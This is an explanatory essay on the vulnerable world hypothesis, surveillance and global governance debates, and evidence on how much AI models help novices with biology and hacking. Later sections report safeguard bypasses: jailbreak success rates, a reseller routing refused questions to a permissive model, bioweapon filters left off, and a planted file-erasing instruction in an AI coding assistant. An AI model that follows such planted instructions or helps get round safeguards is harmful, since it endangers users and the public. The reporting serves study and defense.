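Bostrom suggests several protections against abuse. The system could blur faces and intimate body parts until investigators needed to see them, and both software and people would monitor the officers. Several independent parties might have to give permission before the system could operate. In another version, it would send an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens and involve the authorities only if at least ten of those citizens were suspicious.

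Waiting until the danger was obvious before building any of this might leave too little time. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Setting up the panopticon would take years. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of total control that the wrong person would only have to switch on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That argument is reasonable if people would demand surveillance after a disaster anyway, but much weaker if the disaster never comes, because people would then have built a system that enables tyranny without needing it.

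### Why policing also needs global governance

If a single release of a germ could kill billions, even perfect policing inside most countries would not be enough, because someone could make the germ in one country that refused to watch its citizens. That country might have good reasons to refuse, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom says other states would still have grounds for complaint, and that a strong enough global institution could force the country to comply.

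Policing citizens does not address the danger in a "safe first strike" world, which comes from governments themselves. A government that controls its own citizens can still attack another country, and that control might even make war more likely. Only governance above the level of states, or a very reliable agreement between them, could remove the incentive to strike first.

A world with both powers would come close to Bostrom's earlier idea of a singleton. Under the hypothesis, Bostrom writes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose the necessary measures on everyone else. He is not optimistic that states would agree voluntarily. States spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War and still have not eliminated them, though doing so would have saved money and reduced a danger that everyone acknowledged.

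### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Bostrom argues that mass surveillance and strong global governance would protect civilization against most black balls, and that this is a reason to want them. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is. He also lists reasons against them, including the risks of despotism and conformity, and doesn't say which side outweighs the other. Critics often describe the panopticon as his plan for the world, but that is not quite right, as a reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in his defense.

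Cremer and Kemp are not satisfied by this, pointing out that he published the paper in a policy journal, listed its policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk that more than 2.5 million people have watched. A later article for the general public told readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to make civilization stable. An aspiring autocrat would probably quote that claim without its qualifications.

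They are right that the proposal is more than a thought experiment. But Bostrom would start with fairly ordinary measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials and better systems for whistleblowers. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own machines. He believes these measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

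### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

Almost immediately, the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to something like easy nukes. He also warned against relying too much on governance and said people should weigh its disadvantages against its benefits.

History gives some support to his doubt about the trend. The most destructive weapons so far have gone to states, and no private group has come close to killing a million people. But the hypothesis does not require a steady trend, because one discovery would be enough. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, nobody before 1933 would have had any warning. The lack of a trend is therefore better evidence that the danger is not close than that it will never come.

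*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first point is true, but it offers little protection against a weapon that needs only one user. The second is fair, because the hypothesis only describes what happens if development continues. Society would still have to choose which research to give up, and people who accept the objection disagree about which research that should be.

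Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to reach a point where extinction is nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He assumed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume it without argument. He also admits that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way. Someone could refute the friendly one by inventing a recipe for ruin, but another century of survival would be weak evidence about technologies that nobody had tried yet.

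### The danger of lasting tyranny

A surveillance system strong enough to stop every plotter could also prevent any rebellion against the government running it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined this danger in *The totalitarian threat*. He noted that past totalitarian regimes often softened when a leader died and a less committed successor took over. Better surveillance could help rulers choose loyal successors, and people under a world government, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would have no freer countries to copy.

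Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. These are one economist's guesses, but they allow a comparison with the danger of individual misuse. If misuse had a 0.1 percent chance of devastating civilization each year, the chance over a thousand years would be about 63 percent, and a world government might be worth the risk. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the chance over a thousand years would be about 1 percent, and a world government would be far more dangerous than the misuse it was meant to prevent. A society that loses 15 percent of its people might also recover within a century, while a tyranny of this kind would last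 at least a thousand years.

Cremer and Kemp think the danger would begin well before any world government, because frightened governments tend to take emergency powers and keep them. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its provisions still support much of American surveillance. During the Cold War, the threat of a sudden nuclear attack justified letting the president alone order a nuclear strike.

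They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers available, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is a reason to doubt that such powers save lives, but it does not prove that they cause deaths, since countries that grant them may also handle disasters worse for other reasons.

Their strongest point may be that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. A defender of the panopticon could answer that those programs collected phone and internet records, whereas the freedom tag would film people's hands. The tag would record more, but more data also means more false alarms.

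Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If tighter control makes even a few people feel the same way, the apocalyptic residual grows, and the authorities tighten control again. Ćirković therefore wants governments to resist totalitarianism partly to reduce the number of attackers.

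A novel is poor evidence, and the attackers in the real cases (Aum Shinrikyo, Kaczynski and the Columbine killers) all came from democracies. Still, a few attackers may be reacting to control itself. Kaczynski objected to industrial society largely because it took away people's freedom, and being forced to wear a camera around his neck is unlikely to have changed his mind. Ćirković does not accuse Bostrom of favoring tyranny, and he agrees that the panopticon might be necessary if the world turned out to be unlucky enough.

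### Surveillance that limits the watchers

Nielsen is reluctant to accept the panopticon but does not want to dismiss surveillance entirely. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while leaving everyone at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible.

He is surprised by how little harm some existing surveillance has done. Apple, he writes, knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about an average citizen. He is also encouraged that past surveillance systems were so badly designed, with little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements that nobody has tried. But the freedom officers, unlike Apple, could arrest him, so their mistakes and loyalties would matter much more.

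In his 2026 essay, Nielsen says that nobody yet knows how to build such a system, but he suggests some possible parts. Certain kinds of encryption could let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the order. Related methods could let nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Both methods check for something specified in advance. A system that looked for any possible black ball would have no such list, so someone would have to decide what counted as suspicious. Peterson and her colleagues had the same difficulty with their automated network. Private and narrow surveillance may therefore be achievable for known weapons, but much harder for the unknown ones that led Bostrom to propose watching everyone.

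### How vulnerable is the world?

By February 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only with a large share of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering plausibly lets much smaller groups do world-changing damage at much lower cost.

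He uses "vulnerable world problem" to mean the task of reducing this danger by finding ideas and institutions that let people keep exploring technology without a civilization-scale catastrophe. The same technology can be much more dangerous in one society than in another. A germ, for example, is less of a threat to people who are already immune.

This also leaves more room for defense. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, though he doubts that this will happen with every weapon. Nielsen repeats a point he thinks came from the researcher Carl Shulman: a high-security biological laboratory costs only a few times as much per square foot as property in San Francisco. If plagues became common, rich countries could probably afford to make ordinary buildings much safer. Poor countries might not be able to, and safer buildings would not protect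 people from a homemade hydrogen bomb.

Companies will provide some of this safety voluntarily. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so airlines and manufacturers spend heavily on preventing crashes. But a company whose product helps a stranger start a plague may not lose any customers. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen suggested taxing technologies for the harm they do to outsiders, as a carbon tax does for pollution. Such a tax could make companies more careful about what they sell to a murderer, though it would not stop him.

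If the world's vulnerability is a matter of degree, partial measures like these are worth having even though none can guarantee survival. They would do least against a recipe for ruin that a single person could follow at home with ordinary materials. Nielsen thinks it very likely that superintelligent AI would find such recipes, though he admits that many people with different scientific backgrounds have the opposite intuition. He also thinks that so many technologies are possible that people will never invent most of them, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose to look for.

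## Since 2023: what AI adds to a lone attacker's reach in biology

Nobody has built an assembler, but germs already copy themselves, so someone could harm millions by releasing a contagious one without having to manufacture large quantities of it. This is the main reason people who worry about individual misuse now usually worry about biology first and nanotechnology much later.

Biology has also become cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000, and the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen a lot too. Biologists publish most of what they learn, because other biologists need it to develop vaccines and medicines. Most people lack the skill to understand this literature and use it in a laboratory. Amodei's fear that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of an expert is mainly about this lack of skill, and since 2023 researchers have tried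 to measure how much AI makes up for it.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it. Researchers usually give one group AI and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with AI and the internet ÷ success rate with the internet alone

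An uplift of 4 could mean that a novice's chance of success rises from one in a million to four in a million, or from 20 to 80 percent. Either change would multiply the expected number of successful attacks by four, but the increase matters much more if that number was already substantial. So a study needs to report the starting rate as well as the ratio.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use written plans, exam questions or harmless laboratory work. Each leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do.

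### From written plans to expert questions

The first tests used only text. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The answers alarmed many people, but the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. In a RAND study published the next year, teams planned imaginary biological attacks, and the plans made with AI were not significantly better than those made without it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

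By 2025 the models had improved greatly. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties, got about 22 percent right. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 percent right and beat 94 percent of the experts. Until then, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, companies could cite tests on which AI did worse than experts as evidence that a model was safe, but now they no longer could. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on longer jobs that combine biology with programming, reports that the leading agents match or exceed experts there as well.

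These tests measure what a model can do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this ability a novice can use. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). People with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 percent said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

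The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices seem to have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. A critical essay, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that only one of the eight test sets covered plausibly dangerous work. That objection fairly limits what the study shows about weapons, but the study is still strong evidence that AI can help an untrained person with the part of biology done on a computer.

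### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on the other part comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' filters against dangerous biology were off.

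The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that imitate parts of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. The study mainly measured how many people completed all three of the core tasks.

Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). Experts had predicted 27 percent and skilled forecasters 12 percent. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, which would suggest that AI made people slightly worse. But with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate.

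The partial results favor AI a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though plausible values range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was only about 1.3, compared with the 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 expected if the tasks were independent, perhaps because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next.

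An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, also found a small advantage from using AI that could easily have been due to chance. So in mid-2025 AI probably helped novices somewhat with lab work, but it did not make them competent experimenters.

### Why good answers did not produce good experiments

An expert can write a precise question and notice when the answer is wrong, but a novice often can't do either. Test questions also come with the relevant facts already selected, whereas someone in a laboratory has to work out which of many things went wrong.

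Much laboratory skill is also "tacit knowledge", which people learn by watching and practicing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine. Using AI more did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

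But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task included choosing the right materials from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step as having chosen correctly. Many of them had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task.

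That is a success rate of 41 percent for people with a workable plan, compared with 21 percent (12 out of 56) on the old count. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways too. Even so, bad advice caused a good part of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill, and developers can fix bad advice much faster than people can learn manual skills.

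Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half of the participants with only the internet completed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. However, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they did not have to pay for or stock the laboratory.

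### What newer models may change

The trial is already old, because METR counted four new leading models released while it was still running. METR proposed a large trial every six months. The main difficulty is finding people to organize these trials, since this one cost $1.9 million in total, which is very little for the industry. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

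Two findings suggest the effect could be larger. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. OpenAI had GPT-5 suggest improvements to an ordinary laboratory procedure and revise them over several rounds based on the results, and the model came up with a new mechanism that made the procedure more efficient. People did the physical work, but the model was learning from real experiments, an ability that exam questions do not test.

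*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. In an Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario, and those with AI scored 0.64 on average against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have prevented them from working. Trials of this kind in a real laboratory seem to have tested only novices. This gap matters because there are millions of biology graduates, far more than the 180,000 practiced authors whom Sotos counted, and one with a grudge would start well ahead of the trial's undergraduates.

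### What developers conclude about their own models

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the year's main developments. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would provide it, and the laboratory trial later suggested that the models of that time did not help much.

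Anthropic's findings have since become more definite. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

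These verdicts concern models about a year newer than those in the laboratory trial, so they don't contradict it. But they rest mostly on tests and expert judgment, and no one has shown in a laboratory that a novice with a 2026 model can do what CB-1 describes. Anthropic is also judging its own product. It has reasons both to seem careful and to avoid finding its models too dangerous to sell, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more.

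Anthropic deals with the danger by selling the same model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology, while researchers must apply for access to Mythos. But in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own February assessment (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Contractors are a smaller danger than the general public, but the episode shows that a safeguard may not be working even if a company has announced it. And no company can filter what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

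Another way to judge a model is to compare it with models that people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helped a novice plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The results were not statistically significant, and Reflection treated them as only one piece of evidence. Such comparisons are a sensible way to decide whether one release increases the risk. But if every company compares its model with the last one released, many small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

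### Whether anyone has used AI this way

No publicly known biological attack has involved serious help from AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, though this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time. Lone attackers do consult chatbots, however. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and he was the only person who died. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives.

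The closest thing to evidence from biology is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. All the people involved were working scientists, some with links to governments or the military, who had got around Anthropic's ban on users in their countries. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. Andrew Weber, a former US defense official, was much less cautious, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (quoted in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He may have good reasons, but the published evidence does not establish his claim.

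The cases show little about how many loners want to start a plague, but a good deal about how well safeguards work. In one, the filters kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, when Claude refused a question, a company reselling access to it sent the question to a more permissive competitor. The company was banned but was back within days. In two more, the filters let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons and the researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines.

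Anthropic observes that people who openly state a malicious aim are usually not very sophisticated. The filters should therefore work best against the impulsive, unskilled attacker Amodei fears, as long as he uses a model that has them. They work much worse against a trained biologist who has a plausible reason for every question. Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

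### Materials and DNA orders

An attacker with perfect advice would still need equipment, materials, a workspace and enough practice. Hong and colleagues left the first three out of their study, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. AI might have corrected some of Aum Shinrikyo's errors in biology, but it could not have done the cult's laboratory work.

The most specific barrier is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious. Few other safeguards act at the point where information becomes a physical object. Screening would stop a request whether the customer got the idea from an AI, a textbook or his own research, although it could miss a new danger.

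Many large suppliers have voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009 through an industry group, whose members say they account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. A determined attacker could look for a supplier outside the group, so screening could stop fewer than 80 percent of attackers. Buyers could also bypass suppliers by using small machines to make DNA in their own laboratories. Church and Bostrom wanted tighter control of the machines that make DNA because of such gaps.

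Legal requirements for DNA screening remain incomplete. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but this did not bind anyone else. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. In September 2026 the physician Céline Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). She also pointed out that no law had required Anthropic to block the five research projects.

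Screening every DNA order would cost far less than Bostrom's panopticon and intrude on almost nobody, since few people ever order DNA. It probably offers the most protection for its cost and intrusiveness of any measure against a lone biological attacker, though it would not stop someone who obtained a dangerous organism in another way.

### Mirror bacteria

Screening tries to keep dangerous materials from dangerous people. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria should not be created by anyone, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why.

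Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread irreversibly through the environment. They were not certain, but they thought no one should build such an organism unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

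The warning was persuasive because it went against the research interests of some of the scientists who gave it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. The scientists estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support work aimed at making them. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

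This relinquishment is much narrower than the one Joy proposed, and is of a kind that even his critics accepted. It would give up almost none of the benefits, since chemists can make the useful molecules without a living cell.

Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Deciding where to stop has been harder. Some researchers also want to forbid important intermediate steps, but some chemists who work on mirror molecules reply that this would block valuable medicine to prevent something still far away. As with nanotechnology, research moves toward the danger in small, useful steps, though here the final product is easy to define.

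The restraint still depends mainly on scientists and the people who fund them. It has been fairly easy so far because few of them had much to gain from a mirror cell, but it will be harder to maintain if the intermediate steps become profitable. With AI, the danger may also arrive sooner than the decade estimated in 2024, when AI systems could do less biological research than they can now.

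## Since 2023: AI hacking tools in many hands

Hacking is the closest thing to a real test of what people do with destructive tools, because many people can already get powerful ones. A hacker needs no laboratory or dangerous materials. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) can carry out a whole attack on a computer network, so a hacker needs much less of the hands-on skill that most novices in the biology trial lacked.

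### How quickly the tools improved

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

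These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attacker has to combine many skills. One early range takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which makes a large difference over a year:

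growth per year, doubling every 8 months = 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

growth per year, doubling every 4.7 months = 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

The institute spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one has no deliberate way in, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

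| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, but at this price an attacker could try again after a failure.

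Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, since a well-run company has a fair chance of noticing an intruder who spends 15 hours in its network. But many small companies have nobody watching either, and their networks are usually weaker than Zero Energy.

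Tests on real products give more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", although GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened office network.

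### How soon everyone gets them

People who want to misuse the public version of a leading model have to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get one answer from Astra. But a whole attack takes many answers, and OpenAI monitors suspicious accounts more closely and makes the model refuse more of their requests. These safeguards probably stop most casual users and delay persistent ones.

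Open-weight models remove the obstacle, because users run them on hardware they control and can strip out any refusals. The only protection is that these models are less capable than frontier models, and they are catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap using different tests.

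In December the institute compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to a restricted group in June. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. Neither could break into Zero Energy. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model never refused (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

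Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 therefore kept this level of ability from the public for about five months. Defenders can use such a delay, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as advance notice of what will become available without protections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defense, expects that sometime in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026. If the NCSC is right, people will then be able to download a model that can defeat Zero Energy. Kimi is far too large for a home computer, but people can rent the hardware to run it.

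### Moonshot's removal of attack material

Moonshot had tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it. Its engineers noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws with further training, although they had not meant to teach it hacking. They traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. For the public release, they removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

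Moonshot then compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an in-house test that asks a model to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. So further training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain.

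Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the effect measurable but limited, and AISI's later tests support that judgment. It is probably limited because hacking depends largely on understanding programs very well, which is also what programmers pay for. A company could remove the remaining hacking ability only by selling a worse programming tool. Someone who downloads the model could also retrain it on attack material, though that takes skill and money.

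Moonshot said only that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 percent. Every release could meet Moonshot's standard while the overall danger keeps growing, as with Reflection's comparison of biological risk. Moonshot also argued, in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), that open models help organizations check their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone inspects.

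### What people have done with the tools

People began using AI for crime well before it could defeat a hardened network. Anthropic published the most detailed early case in a threat report in August 2025. A criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The AI helped break in, choose which files to take, judge how much each victim could afford and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not report what anyone paid, so the losses are unknown.

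The same report described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic thought he could not have built it without AI. This is uplift in the sense used for biology, and it reached his buyers as well as him, since they needed even less skill than he did.

Some of the suspects are teenagers. In February 2025 Japanese police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16, accused of using ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into customers' accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. They reportedly made about $50,000 by selling phone lines they opened in other people's names. In December police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of data on about seven million customers of an internet café chain. He had also used ChatGPT, and reportedly said he enjoyed finding weaknesses. Rees had worried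 about people with the mindset of virus writers, and this suspect seems to fit that description better than the extortionists do.

In early 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker wanted money and had only modest skills, and AI mostly let them carry out simple attacks on many victims. They relied on weak passwords and exposed controls, and moved on to easier targets when one was properly protected.

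Sabotage for its own sake is harder to find. In July 2025 someone slipped an instruction to erase users' files into an official release of Amazon's AI programming assistant, which had almost a million installations. It did not work, and Amazon found no damage. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that he had made the instruction faulty on purpose, to embarrass the company. If that is true, he held back much as the bulldozer driver in Colorado did.

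Low costs also make more victims worth attacking. An extortionist who cares only about money will attack when

chance that the victim pays × ransom > cost of the attack

Suppose the ransom is $10,000 and an expert charges $100 an hour for 20 hours of work. The attack then costs $2,000 and makes sense only if at least 20 percent of victims pay. At $42 an attack, it makes sense if 0.42 percent pay. The ransom and the wage are invented, and the $42 comes from a simulated network without defenders, but cheaper attacks clearly make it worthwhile to target dentists and village schools that were never worth an expert's time. The number of attacks could rise almost fiftyfold even if no one else turned to crime.

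### What the counts can show

In September 2026 the NCSC had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. On November 24 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed freely available attack software, used with either cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The most popular of these attack programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get.

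The agency gave no count, so nobody outside it can tell how large the rise was. The total number of attacks may not have risen, since criminals who were already active may have switched to AI tools. Investigators recognize AI in an attack only if it leaves traces, and they look for those traces much harder than they did two years ago. AI companies' threat reports are also biased because each company sees only the criminals it catches using its own models, and nobody sees most of what people do with open-weight models at home.

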